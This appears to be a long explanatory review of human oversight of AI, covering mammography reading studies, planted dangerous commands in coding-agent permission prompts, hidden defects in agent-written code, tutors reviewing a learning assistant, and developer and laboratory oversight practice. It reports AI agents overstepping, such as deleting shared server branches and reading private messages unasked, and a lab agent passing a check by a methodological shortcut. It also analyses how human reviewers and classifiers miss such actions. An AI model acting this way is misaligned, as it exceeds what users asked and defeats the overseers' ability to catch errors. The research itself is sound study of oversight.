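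MASAI and the experiment with wrong suggestions measured different things, so their results need not conflict. In the experiment, Dratsch and colleagues measured how often radiologists caught an AI's errors. MASAI measured what happened to women under a whole arrangement, including the AI, the radiologists, and the rule for deciding who reads what, but didn't count how many wrong AI outputs the radiologists corrected. Its radiologists may have been as easily misled as those in the experiment, and the arrangement may still have done well because the AI was seldom wrong and drew attention to cancers the radiologists would otherwise have missed.

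A health service choosing a screening method needs evidence from a trial like MASAI. The experiment can't show whether AI improves screening, because the researchers decided how often the AI was wrong. If the service also relies on its radiologists to catch a malfunction, it needs evidence from tests with known errors, because MASAI didn't test whether radiologists would notice if an update made the AI worse. It then has to consider whether radiologists behave in such tests as they do at work.

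### The laboratory effect

*The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) compared how nine experienced radiologists read mammograms in the laboratory and in the clinic. In the laboratory, each radiologist re-read mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of the nine had seen. On average, their decisions to recall women for further tests were significantly better in the clinic, where the radiologists also differed less from one another.

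A later Australian study, *Screening Mammography* (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2013), had a different result. Ten expert readers each re-read 200 mammograms from their own past work. Agreement between their clinic and test readings was between 0.69 and 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.77 for another group who read one set twice under identical conditions. Where performance differed, it was better in the test, probably because readers found more of the cancers.

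Soh and colleagues think the earlier result may come from a difference in information. In the American study, radiologists had software that marked suspicious areas when they worked in the clinic, but not during the test. The Australian researchers kept such conditions the same and found that moving the test from the readers' usual workplace to a laboratory made little difference, but agreement was lowest when readers couldn't see a woman's earlier mammograms. If that is right, much of the laboratory effect comes from leaving information out of the test, and researchers could avoid this by including it.

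The Australian result also has a weakness, because the researchers chose the mammograms by how the reader had originally judged them, and up to half of the cancers in each set were ones the reader had missed. People who re-read cases they got wrong will tend to do better the second time by chance alone. Both studies indicate that a test can misstate how well radiologists perform in the clinic, but they differ on whether it usually overstates their performance.

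### The prevalence effect

Disease is also much rarer in the clinic than in tests. In North America, about three or four women in every 1,000 screened have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016). In a test, often half of the women have it.

In an experiment published in 2005 by the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022). The tendency to miss targets more often when they are rarer is called the prevalence effect.

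The usual explanation for missing rare targets is that people who seldom find anything demand stronger evidence and give up the search sooner. Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that false alarms typically fall along with hits, which is consistent with people demanding stronger evidence. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes instead that people's minds wander more often when there is little to find. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, as it does with automation bias.

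In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) doubted that people fail to see rare targets. Twenty young adults looked for a tool among other objects, and only half of them could press a key to correct their previous answer.

| Images containing a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
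| 2% | 31% | 10% |

People who could correct themselves showed no significant prevalence effect. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that these people had noticed the tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. But with ten people in each group, the rise from 4% to 10% may be a real effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. Wolfe's team found that misses stayed high when they penalised people for answering too fast, which suggests that haste doesn't fully explain the misses.

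Fleck and Mitroff also questioned whether the effect applied to radiologists, who they said spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image. They cited a 2003 laboratory study led by Gur in which prevalence made no significant difference to radiologists' accuracy. Like the review of bail risk tools, that study measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which would not change if radiologists simply became less suspicious. Gur's team re-examined the data in 2008 and found a shift in the radiologists' confidence ratings consistent with such a change.

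### Cancers hidden in a hospital's workload

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect in a working clinic. Over nine months, they inserted 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal workload of an American hospital under fictitious names. Anyone who tried to file a final report of an abnormality learned that the case was a test. Because no current patient depended on the answer, the researchers could do what would have been unethical at the child-welfare hotline. The extra cases raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%. Later, six of the hospital's 14 participating radiologists read all 100 cases in one session.

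The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the test session. In the test, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers that they or a colleague had missed in the clinic, so those seven were clearly visible. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic, at 20% compared with 27%, but that difference could be due to chance.

The radiologists moved both from real work to a test and from rare cancers to common ones. Evans and colleagues argue that testing these changes separately is hardly feasible, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their real patients had cancer, and a laboratory session with 1% cancers would need thousands of normal mammograms. The researchers doubt that motivation explains the result, since people should try harder for patients they believe are real. But false alarms do less harm in a test, where no healthy woman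 gets an alarming letter, and this could make radiologists more willing to report a doubtful finding.

Mitroff's later work also supports the effect. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a search game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time. Since any one sign of breast cancer is rarer than breast cancer itself, radiologists may have particular trouble with unusual signs.

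### Both effects in one set of mammograms

The laboratory effect suggests that radiologists perform better at work than in tests, while the prevalence effect suggests that they miss more cancers there. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) reports data consistent with both. The study used 758 Swedish mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, and compared the original screening decisions with those of three radiologists who read the images in a test. The radiologists read the images without AI, then with it six weeks later. In the d′ values, which this report calculates from the published counts, the signal is a cancer rather than an AI error.

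| Reading | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% | 2.4 |
| Test without AI | 81% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Test with AI | 75% | 86% | 1.8 |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% | 2.2 |

Radiologists found far more cancers in the test than in the clinic, as the prevalence effect predicts. They also raised so many false alarms that they were worse overall at telling cancers from healthy tissue, as Gur and colleagues had found. However, the test used different readers, who had no earlier images, biopsy history or reports of symptoms to go on.

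The AI had a threshold suited to ordinary screening, and it moved the radiologists towards it. After seeing its output, they withdrew a suspicion of cancer 168 times and added one only six times. In 57 of the withdrawals, the woman did have cancer. The net result was 23 fewer cancers found and 71 fewer healthy women recalled. The test had equal numbers of women with and without cancer, but a real screening programme has hundreds of healthy women for each one with cancer, so the balance between missed cancers and avoided recalls would be quite different there.

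Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also point out that sorting mammograms by risk with AI changes how common cancer is among the images a radiologist reads. A radiologist who reads only the high-risk images will see more cancers and may become more suspicious. MASAI sorted mammograms this way with no overall rise in false alarms, but its published totals don't show whether radiologists' thresholds moved in opposite directions for high-risk and low-risk images.

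### When the rare event is an AI error

In human oversight, the rare event may be a wrong AI output instead of a cancer. If the prevalence effect holds there too, tests with many planted errors overstate the share of errors people catch at work. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study received a wrong suggestion in 12 of 40 cases and still followed most of them. With an AI that errs in one case out of a hundred, they might catch an even smaller share. But at work they would usually have earlier images and often a second reader, so no formula can convert the test result into a clinical one.

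Hiding known cases in the normal workload avoids much of this problem, and Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could do it routinely to measure how many cancers they miss. This works only if the hidden cases are few, because adding many would change the prevalence, and therefore the behaviour the hospital wants to measure.

Other researchers have planted extra targets, hoping to keep people alert. In a simulation of breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), participants found more targets as a result. But false alarms almost tripled in one of the experiments, to about 20%, and participants got no better at telling targets from harmless images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports more success with motivation and with misleading feedback about performance, though a hospital would struggle to mislead its staff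 for long. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the effect as stubborn after two decades of attempts to reduce it.

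## Planted errors in work with coding agents

Software suits this kind of research because a researcher can put a known fault into a program and show with a test that it is there. A coding agent is an AI system that writes code and acts on a computer, for example by editing files, running commands or installing software. Its users can review its commands before they run, its finished code, or both.

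A command is a line of text that makes the computer do something, such as delete a folder. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode in which the user approves or rejects most commands, file edits and network connections at a permission prompt before they happen. Code review comes after the agent has finished a piece of work, and there is usually time to test the code, whereas a bad command can do damage immediately and leave no trace in the code.

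Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code may still approve its actions without a close look. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help. Among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action this way, compared with 43% of those who hadn't.

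The prompts add to the difficulty because they show a command instead of its effect, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out. A request to run a set-up script looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that measured how many dangerous commands people let through, which a survey can't show. The 1,053 participants were paid testers, hired through a research vendor, who did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

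Of the 1,053 testers, 143 blocked the command, a hit rate of 13.6%. With so many testers, the margin of error is only about two percentage points.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model (the classifier) reviews actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, or about 5%, so in this test a person checking after the classifier would have added very little.

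Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Habit could explain the drop. So could the prevalence effect described in the previous section, since somebody who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people rather than following the same people over time. Testers who approve everything quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group could contain more of them. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the dangerous command or say how many testers were in each group. The design also can't show whether a few people catch nearly everything or many people each catch a command occasionally.

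The article gives no false-alarm rate for the testers either. Users of Claude Code reject about 3% of permission prompts in live use. If the testers rejected harmless commands at that rate, their d′ was about 0.8. If they rejected 13.6% of harmless commands, their d′ was zero, like Overseer B's in the first section.

### A test with more errors and fewer prompts

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured both rates in a different task. People without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. In one group, 34 people had to approve or deny each of the assistant's 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, for example by reading private messages.

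This group blocked 59.6% of the seven actions counted as errors and let 94.1% of the required actions through, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. The prompts described each action in plain language, and a much larger share of the actions were wrong than in Anthropic's study. The result also depends on what counts as an error. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would consider helpful, and only 4 of the 34 people blocked it. Without that action, the group would have blocked 68% of the errors.

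Yan's results give little sign that people are more careful when they see fewer prompts. In a second group, an AI model approved eight of the required actions, so participants saw only ten prompts, seven of them for actions nobody had requested. They approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% in the group that saw all 18 prompts. But the study took about 11 minutes on average, so it can't show how people behave after approving commands all afternoon.

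### What the testers had at stake

Anthropic's testers had no project of their own to lose if they approved a command that would delete every file in the test environment. Some may have realised this and taken less care. But people who know that they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. It isn't clear which effect was stronger.

It's also unclear who the testers were. The article's text calls them "professional testers", but a chart caption calls them developers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes this discrepancy in a blog post with the same title as the article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Experienced developers might recognise a dangerous command more easily than professional software testers.

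Anthropic's study compared auto mode with the manual review it was replacing, and the same article announced that auto mode would become the default on several plans. This is a reason to want someone else to repeat the study, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. The article doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how easy they were to recognise.

Researchers plant such commands because real ones are rare. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 post by Anthropic, reports that the company had only 52 real examples of the agent overstepping, all from its employees' sessions. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

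In one incident from the post, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning separate versions of the code, and the agent tried to delete branches on a shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. To catch this, a reviewer has to know what the user wanted. A plainly dangerous command doesn't test that kind of judgement, and a tester without a project could hardly exercise it. Real users may therefore miss more of these ambiguous commands than of the planted ones, or they may miss fewer because they know what they asked for.

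### What usage records can show

Records of live use come from people working on their own projects, but these records usually lack a ground truth. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Like any override rate, the 3% rejection rate doesn't show whether users rejected the right commands. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but believes many users approve prompts by reflex.

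The company contrasts this with plans, which the agent can write before it changes any files. Users reject 39% of plans, but a rejected plan isn't necessarily a caught error. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that users choose "No, keep planning" and then tell the agent what to change, so they may simply have had a better idea. The figure does show that users don't approve everything the agent puts in front of them. People probably engage more with plans because a plan is easier to read than a command and there is only one to review.

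Many users have also switched off some or all of the prompts. As of June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts people still see. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed and surveyed software practitioners. They conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and that software therefore shouldn't treat it as a stable preference.

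Users can approve fewer of an agent's actions without overseeing it less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news article on an earlier Anthropic analysis, reports that new users let the agent work without approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work. Some interruptions were corrections, but others happened because the agent was slow or the user had already got enough help, so the interruption rate doesn't show how many errors users caught.

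*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether people spend less time on each review while their approval rate stays the same. This could mean that their attention is fading, or that they have learned to recognise routine commands quickly. Planted errors would help to tell the two apart.

### Harm in live sessions

Anthropic also tried to measure harm in live use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that allow the company to analyse their data. An AI model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

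Users were not randomly assigned to one mode or the other. Anthropic advises people to review actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will include more work that could cause serious harm, so manual review will look worse even if it is just as good.

The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, of which 6 contain serious harm. If the systems flag 100 manual sessions and 250 auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, then 6% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto sessions contain serious harm, even though the modes are equally safe. To compare the modes, Anthropic would need the rate of harm among all sessions, preferably with users assigned to modes at random. The experiment with planted commands is better evidence, since every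 command went to both a tester and the classifier.

### Defects hidden in finished code

Dissanayake and colleagues planted errors in the code instead. Their 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, all knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent for six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a fault that an automatic check caught, and one with a defect that the check missed. Participants could read and edit the code, try it on their own examples and question the agent. They were warned in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee a correct program.

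They resolved 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which there was a result, or 39%. The rate varied widely by task.

| Task | Hidden defect | Resolved | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Show each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
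| Order a waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Combine duplicate tags | Treats upper and lower case as different when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The overall figure depends on which tasks were chosen. It would be 32% without the bills and 46% without the class times. The researchers hadn't noticed such large differences in difficulty during their pilot, which suggests that it is hard to plant errors of a known difficulty.

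Participants rarely failed because they did no checking at all. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond running the required check. In 23, they only did something general, such as rerunning the example supplied or asking the agent to "check" its work. In 40, they tested something relevant to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. Participants recognised the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed another two defects without such a test. For the bills, one test that could reveal the defect was to enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the total came to zero. Testing a cancelled charge was also sensible, but it couldn't expose this defect.

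Participants resolved 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three programs had done. One participant, who had failed a task after feeling sure of all three, began to suspect "a trap in the questions". People checked about as often in the second round but recognised more of the defects. Practice may also have helped. This rise doesn't contradict the decline among Anthropic's testers, because there is no indication that those testers learned how they were doing during the session. At work, people may not learn of a hidden defect for months.

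Seeing a visible fault may also have briefly made participants more careful. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible fault, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence.

### Which measures tracked success

Dissanayake and colleagues logged what participants typed, what they ran and what they asked the agent. Smart glasses tracked their gaze, a watch recorded heart and breathing measures, and participants rated their confidence and thoroughness after each task.

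Participants were nearly as confident when they failed as when they succeeded. On a 5-point scale, their confidence averaged 4.12 for failures and 4.30 for successes in the first round, and 3.94 and 4.22 in the second. Of the 43 failures for which participants gave a rating, 34 (79%) came with a 4 or 5. A manager who asked these people whether their program was ready would have learned almost nothing about hidden defects. Confidence didn't fall significantly in the second round, even though participants had seen their earlier results by then.

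Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only when the researchers compared ratings from the same person. The sixteen participants who resolved one hidden defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. Some people give high ratings in general, so a 4 from one person and a 3 from another don't show who checked more carefully.

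Time spent was the clearest sign of whether participants resolved the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 on those where they missed it. When they resolved it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. But some of the extra time may be a result of finding the defect, because participants then had to fix it and test the program again. Requiring everybody to spend ten minutes per program therefore wouldn't necessarily help them resolve more defects.

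The sensors added little. Some gaze measures differed between successes and failures overall, but the difference disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared tasks done by the same person. The heart and breathing measures from the watch didn't distinguish successes from failures, and the pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to use.

Skill in Python mattered more than experience with agents. Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used agents did no better than others. This fits *SWE-chat* (2026), which reports that users in real coding sessions typically caught errors only when they inspected the agent's output.

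### Why 13.6% and 39% are not comparable

It would be wrong to conclude from these two experiments that people are three times as good at checking code as at checking commands. (The 39% of hidden defects resolved also has nothing to do with the 39% of plans rejected.)

Anthropic's testers were busy with a coding task when the dangerous command appeared, and nobody had told them that their response to it mattered. But the task for Dissanayake and colleagues' participants was to get the program right. They had a list of requirements and a warning that the automatic check was incomplete, and after every program they had to rate how thoroughly they had checked it, which also served as a reminder to check.

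They also had several minutes for each program, while a permission prompt holds up the work until somebody answers it. They had more reason to be suspicious too, because four of their six programs were faulty, two of them visibly, whereas each tester saw a single planted command, in some cases after more than 50 ordinary ones.

The testers caught a smaller share of the dangerous commands than the other participants did of the hidden defects, even though the commands should have been easier to catch. Anyone who reads and understands a clearly dangerous command should catch it, while a hidden defect may need a well-chosen test. Most of the testers probably didn't read the command closely or didn't care what happened to the test environment, and training in how to recognise dangerous commands would do little about either. The people who missed hidden defects had usually tried to check, and might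 benefit from learning how to design a test.

Success was also harder with the code. A tester could block a command with one response, with or without a reason, but a participant had to find the defect and repair it. If recognising the defect had been enough, the success rate would have been at least 42% instead of 39%.

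## Oversight staff followed at work for months

The coding experiments in the previous section observed people for a session or two, but oversight staff do the same work week after week, alongside their other duties, and may get bored with it or stop believing it matters. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors at their own university in Germany for three months to see how the work changes over time.

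### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

The tutors taught on a statistics course for computer science students. They held tutorials, marked exercises and oversaw an AI learning assistant, a chatbot that 159 students used for set exercises. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week, look for undesirable behaviour by the assistant and write down what it should have done differently. The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant. If each interaction was a separate conversation, tutors who read only the minimum for twelve weeks would have read at most 480, or about a fifth.

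The lecturer wanted to know how good the tutors' feedback was before letting it change the assistant. The researchers therefore used the feedback only once, in week 9, to revise the assistant's standing instructions.

In this method, called action research, researchers study a problem in a real workplace, change something and see what happens. One researcher sat in on the tutors' twelve weekly meetings and took notes, but did not record the meetings or join in. The tutors attended one-hour workshops after 6 and 12 weeks, where they wrote down their experiences and sorted them into groups. They also filled in four questionnaires over the term. None of the researchers helped run the course, which made it easier for tutors to complain.

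The researchers studied job quality because they expect it to affect how well people do the job. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight include control over one's own conduct and the intention to reduce the risk, and both are harder to sustain in a job that seems pointless. *Give Me a Choice* (2024) partly supports the connection. In this experiment, 274 participants supervised simulated drones through ten critical situations, and an AI offered them one, two, four or all six of the possible actions. People who were offered only one action did better because the AI was always right, but they felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful, increasingly so as the session went on. Among those who had a choice, people who felt more autonomous performed better. A short test would favour offering one action, but it couldn't show how people would perform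 after months of working that way.

The tutor study looked for five qualities of good work: it is stimulating, lets people feel competent (mastery), leaves them some autonomy, connects them with others and is tolerable. The list comes from research on work design and from earlier workshops run by the same lead researcher, described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025). Twelve people with grading experience had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading everything themselves, which they found inefficient and frustrating.

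### Boredom, doubt and no agreed standard

Six tutors described the work as repetitive in the first workshop, and all eight did in the second. They called it "tiring", "boring" and "like a chore". At the first weekly meetings they seemed to think improving the assistant was worthwhile, but they mentioned the task less as the term went on. The workload was manageable, and they had enough freedom in how they did the work. One tutor objected that the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students.

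The tutors also doubted that their feedback had any effect. Seven of them raised this in the first workshop and all eight in the second. Their doubts were reasonable, because nothing they wrote changed the assistant before week 9, and it changed only once afterwards. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the tutors had little power to change what the system did. Faas and colleagues conclude that better screens can't make up for this.

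A third problem was that nobody had decided how the assistant should behave, for example how much a hint should give away. Tutors noticed that their feedback contradicted their colleagues' and asked for a common standard. One tutor realised they had criticised something in one conversation and its opposite in another.

Without a standard, nobody can calculate a hit rate. If one tutor objects to a revealing hint and another approves a similar one, neither is wrong until somebody decides what a good hint is. An interface can show tutors where they disagree, but the lecturer or the organisation has to settle the question. Otherwise, the answer depends on which tutor opens the conversation. The researchers also had to make such choices in week 9, when they combined the tutors' feedback into a single set of instructions that told the assistant to keep its explanations of context short and give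 less away in its hints.

### From remarks to findings

The researchers reached these findings through thematic analysis, a method for finding patterns in what people say. They transcribed the workshops, read everything closely and gave each relevant remark a code, a short label close to the speaker's own words. They then grouped similar codes into themes, checked the themes against the material and combined the results of the two workshops. For example, one tutor didn't "know whether it helps" and another didn't know "if ALA is affected" (ALA is the assistant). The researchers put both remarks in a theme called clarity of impact, which they placed under mastery.

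Two researchers, one of whom had run the workshops, did the initial coding, and the whole team refined the themes. They used the reflexive version of the method, which treats the researchers' own knowledge as a resource instead of trying to remove its influence. Another team might therefore group the same remarks differently. The five qualities were also in place before the coding began, so a complaint that fitted none of them was less likely to become a theme. Other researchers can check the interpretation because the team published the workshop transcripts, meeting notes and questionnaire answers.

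The number of tutors who raised a problem describes only this group, not oversight staff in general. Faas and colleagues consider eight people too few for statistical tests. For example, if a new interface made no difference and each tutor's rating was equally likely to rise or fall, at least seven of the eight ratings would still move in the same direction 7% of the time. That is above the usual 5% limit for a significant result, so only a unanimous change would be significant.

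After the interface changed, the mastery ratings rose for seven tutors and stayed the same for the eighth. Leaving out the eighth, all seven ratings would move in the same direction by chance 1.6% of the time. But the researchers rated five qualities, and the chance that at least one would show such agreement is nearly 8%. The calculation also assumes that people answer independently, but these eight met weekly to discuss the same job.

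### Which changes to the interface helped

In week 9 the researchers gave the tutors five new features, along with the revised assistant.

| Change | What it allowed | How it worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Choosing conversations by length and other criteria | Gave tutors more control and variety, though the work was still repetitive |
| Peer sharing | Posting a conversation and a comment for all tutors to see | Created "a sense of community" |
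| Feedback inbox | Receiving comments on their own feedback | Valued, but tutors wanted comments more often |
| Revised assistant | Seeing an effect of their feedback | Valued, but tutors wanted continual changes |
| Save for later | Setting a conversation aside | Little discussed; one tutor used it to collect cases to talk over with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Writing to the anonymous student | Allowed more direct corrections, but students couldn't reply |

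The questionnaire results partly contradict the workshops. Tutors praised the contact with colleagues, yet all but one rated how relational the task was the same as before or lower. Faas and colleagues suggest that peer sharing made them notice what they had been missing. The choice of questions may also be responsible. One of the two relational items was about whether the work significantly affected other people's lives, and a page for sharing odd conversations would hardly change that answer. The mastery items covered feedback and clear goals, but not whether the tutors' work changed the assistant, so mastery ratings could rise while the tutors still doubted their impact.

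The tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, and all the changes came at once, during the busiest time of term. Without a comparison group, the study can't separate the features' effects from one another, or from the effects of practice and exam pressure.

Filtering for interesting conversations, the most popular feature, may help tutors enjoy the work more and pay closer attention, but it leaves the dull conversations unread, and some of those may contain errors. An organisation could let staff choose some cases and assign the rest at random. The randomly assigned cases would also give it a fair sample of the assistant's behaviour.

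### Developers who delegate to agents

Oversight differs when the people doing it can shape the AI's work in advance. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to take part. The researchers relied on the developers' accounts of their work and did not observe them doing it.

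The developers described four forms of oversight. Before a task, they set limits, for example by listing things the agent must never delete (a priori control), and worked out a plan with the agent (co-planning). During the task they could watch the agent (real-time monitoring), and afterwards they checked the result (post hoc review). The interviewers acknowledge that this division partly reflects their questions, because they had asked what people did before, during and after a task.

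Experiments usually leave out the first two forms. Anthropic's testers, for instance, could only approve or block the planted command. A developer who has already barred an agent from deleting files may never see such a command, and a hit rate doesn't measure that kind of prevention.

The developers rarely monitored agents in real time. For software that customers would use, they mostly delegated small tasks, which one of them said took "a few dozen seconds to a minute", so they could wait for the result. This may not hold for agents that work for hours. Reviewing the result was the most common form of oversight, and Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers used:

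- They treated the agreed plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well.

One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that they "looked legit". The researchers consider the shortcuts necessary because there is more material than anyone can read. But the second shortcut would have missed every hidden defect in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, because all of them got past the automatic check. Some developers were stricter with code that had to fit into a larger system, and one insisted on reading and approving every line.

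Watching people work can reveal things they don't mention in interviews. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers by video call for about 40 minutes as they supervised agents on their own projects. The developers thought aloud as they worked, then drew diagrams of how they had supervised the agent. The researchers identified seven stages, including waiting for the agent, fixing code by hand and updating instructions for later tasks. Waiting isn't among the four forms in the interview study, perhaps because few people would call it oversight. But this method also influences the results, because the researchers showed participants an older model of supervision before they drew their diagrams.

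### Fieldwork in a biology laboratory

Scientists have to judge how an agent reached a result as well as the result itself. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes a team of biologists and computer scientists who test agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. The report doesn't give the number of people its researchers observed or how long they observed them, but the field notes it cites date from October to December 2025.

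In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but the agent used only one fly. By luck, that fly was close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked, and the lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

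This is a problem for any study that treats the final answer as ground truth. A scientist who rejected the result would have been right, but the study would record a false alarm.

Passi and Singh describe three oversight practices: auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it in real time and steering the agent beforehand with instructions. Auditing can be slow. In one study they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Steering requires a compromise between sparse instructions, which leave the agent to guess at the method, and detailed ones, which take away much of the benefit of delegating.

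There is less evidence on monitoring, because the team didn't watch agents continuously. In the report's example, the lead researcher used a graph of a fly's leg movements to check whether an analysis still made sense. Left and right legs should alternate, so traces that rise and fall together reveal a mistake. But the graph can still look plausible when every label is off by one video frame, which can happen if an agent moves data between a programming language that counts from zero and another that starts at one.

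The three practices closely match the four forms in the developer study, but Passi worked on both studies, so the match isn't independent confirmation. The laboratory team was also testing agents rather than relying on them for its research, so it probably examined their work more thoroughly than a busy scientist would.

### Slow changes and missed errors

A longer study can catch problems that don't appear in the first weeks. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt, Passi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a year-long study of 42 cancer specialists and other hospital staff whose employer had introduced AI to plan radiation treatment. Planning became 15% faster and people reported more confidence, but after a few months some began to worry. One specialist said "My intuition is rusting" and admitted to approving plans too quickly.

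Such remarks don't show how many bad plans the specialists approved. Several different plans may suit the same patient, so the researchers had no simple ground truth. In the tutor study, too, nobody knows how many poor answers the tutors overlooked, or whether they overlooked fewer with the new interface. More satisfied staff may catch more errors, but neither study measured that.

The researchers may also have changed what they were studying. The tutors spent two hours in workshops discussing what was wrong with their task, which could have made them more critical of it or more interested in it. Contact with colleagues became a topic only after the researchers had added a feature for it. The same team designed the features and then asked whether they helped, so some tutors may have said yes out of politeness. At the hospital, Ehsan and colleagues responded to staff concerns by adding a display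 of who had made each earlier decision and why, so the later months don't show what would have happened with the original system.

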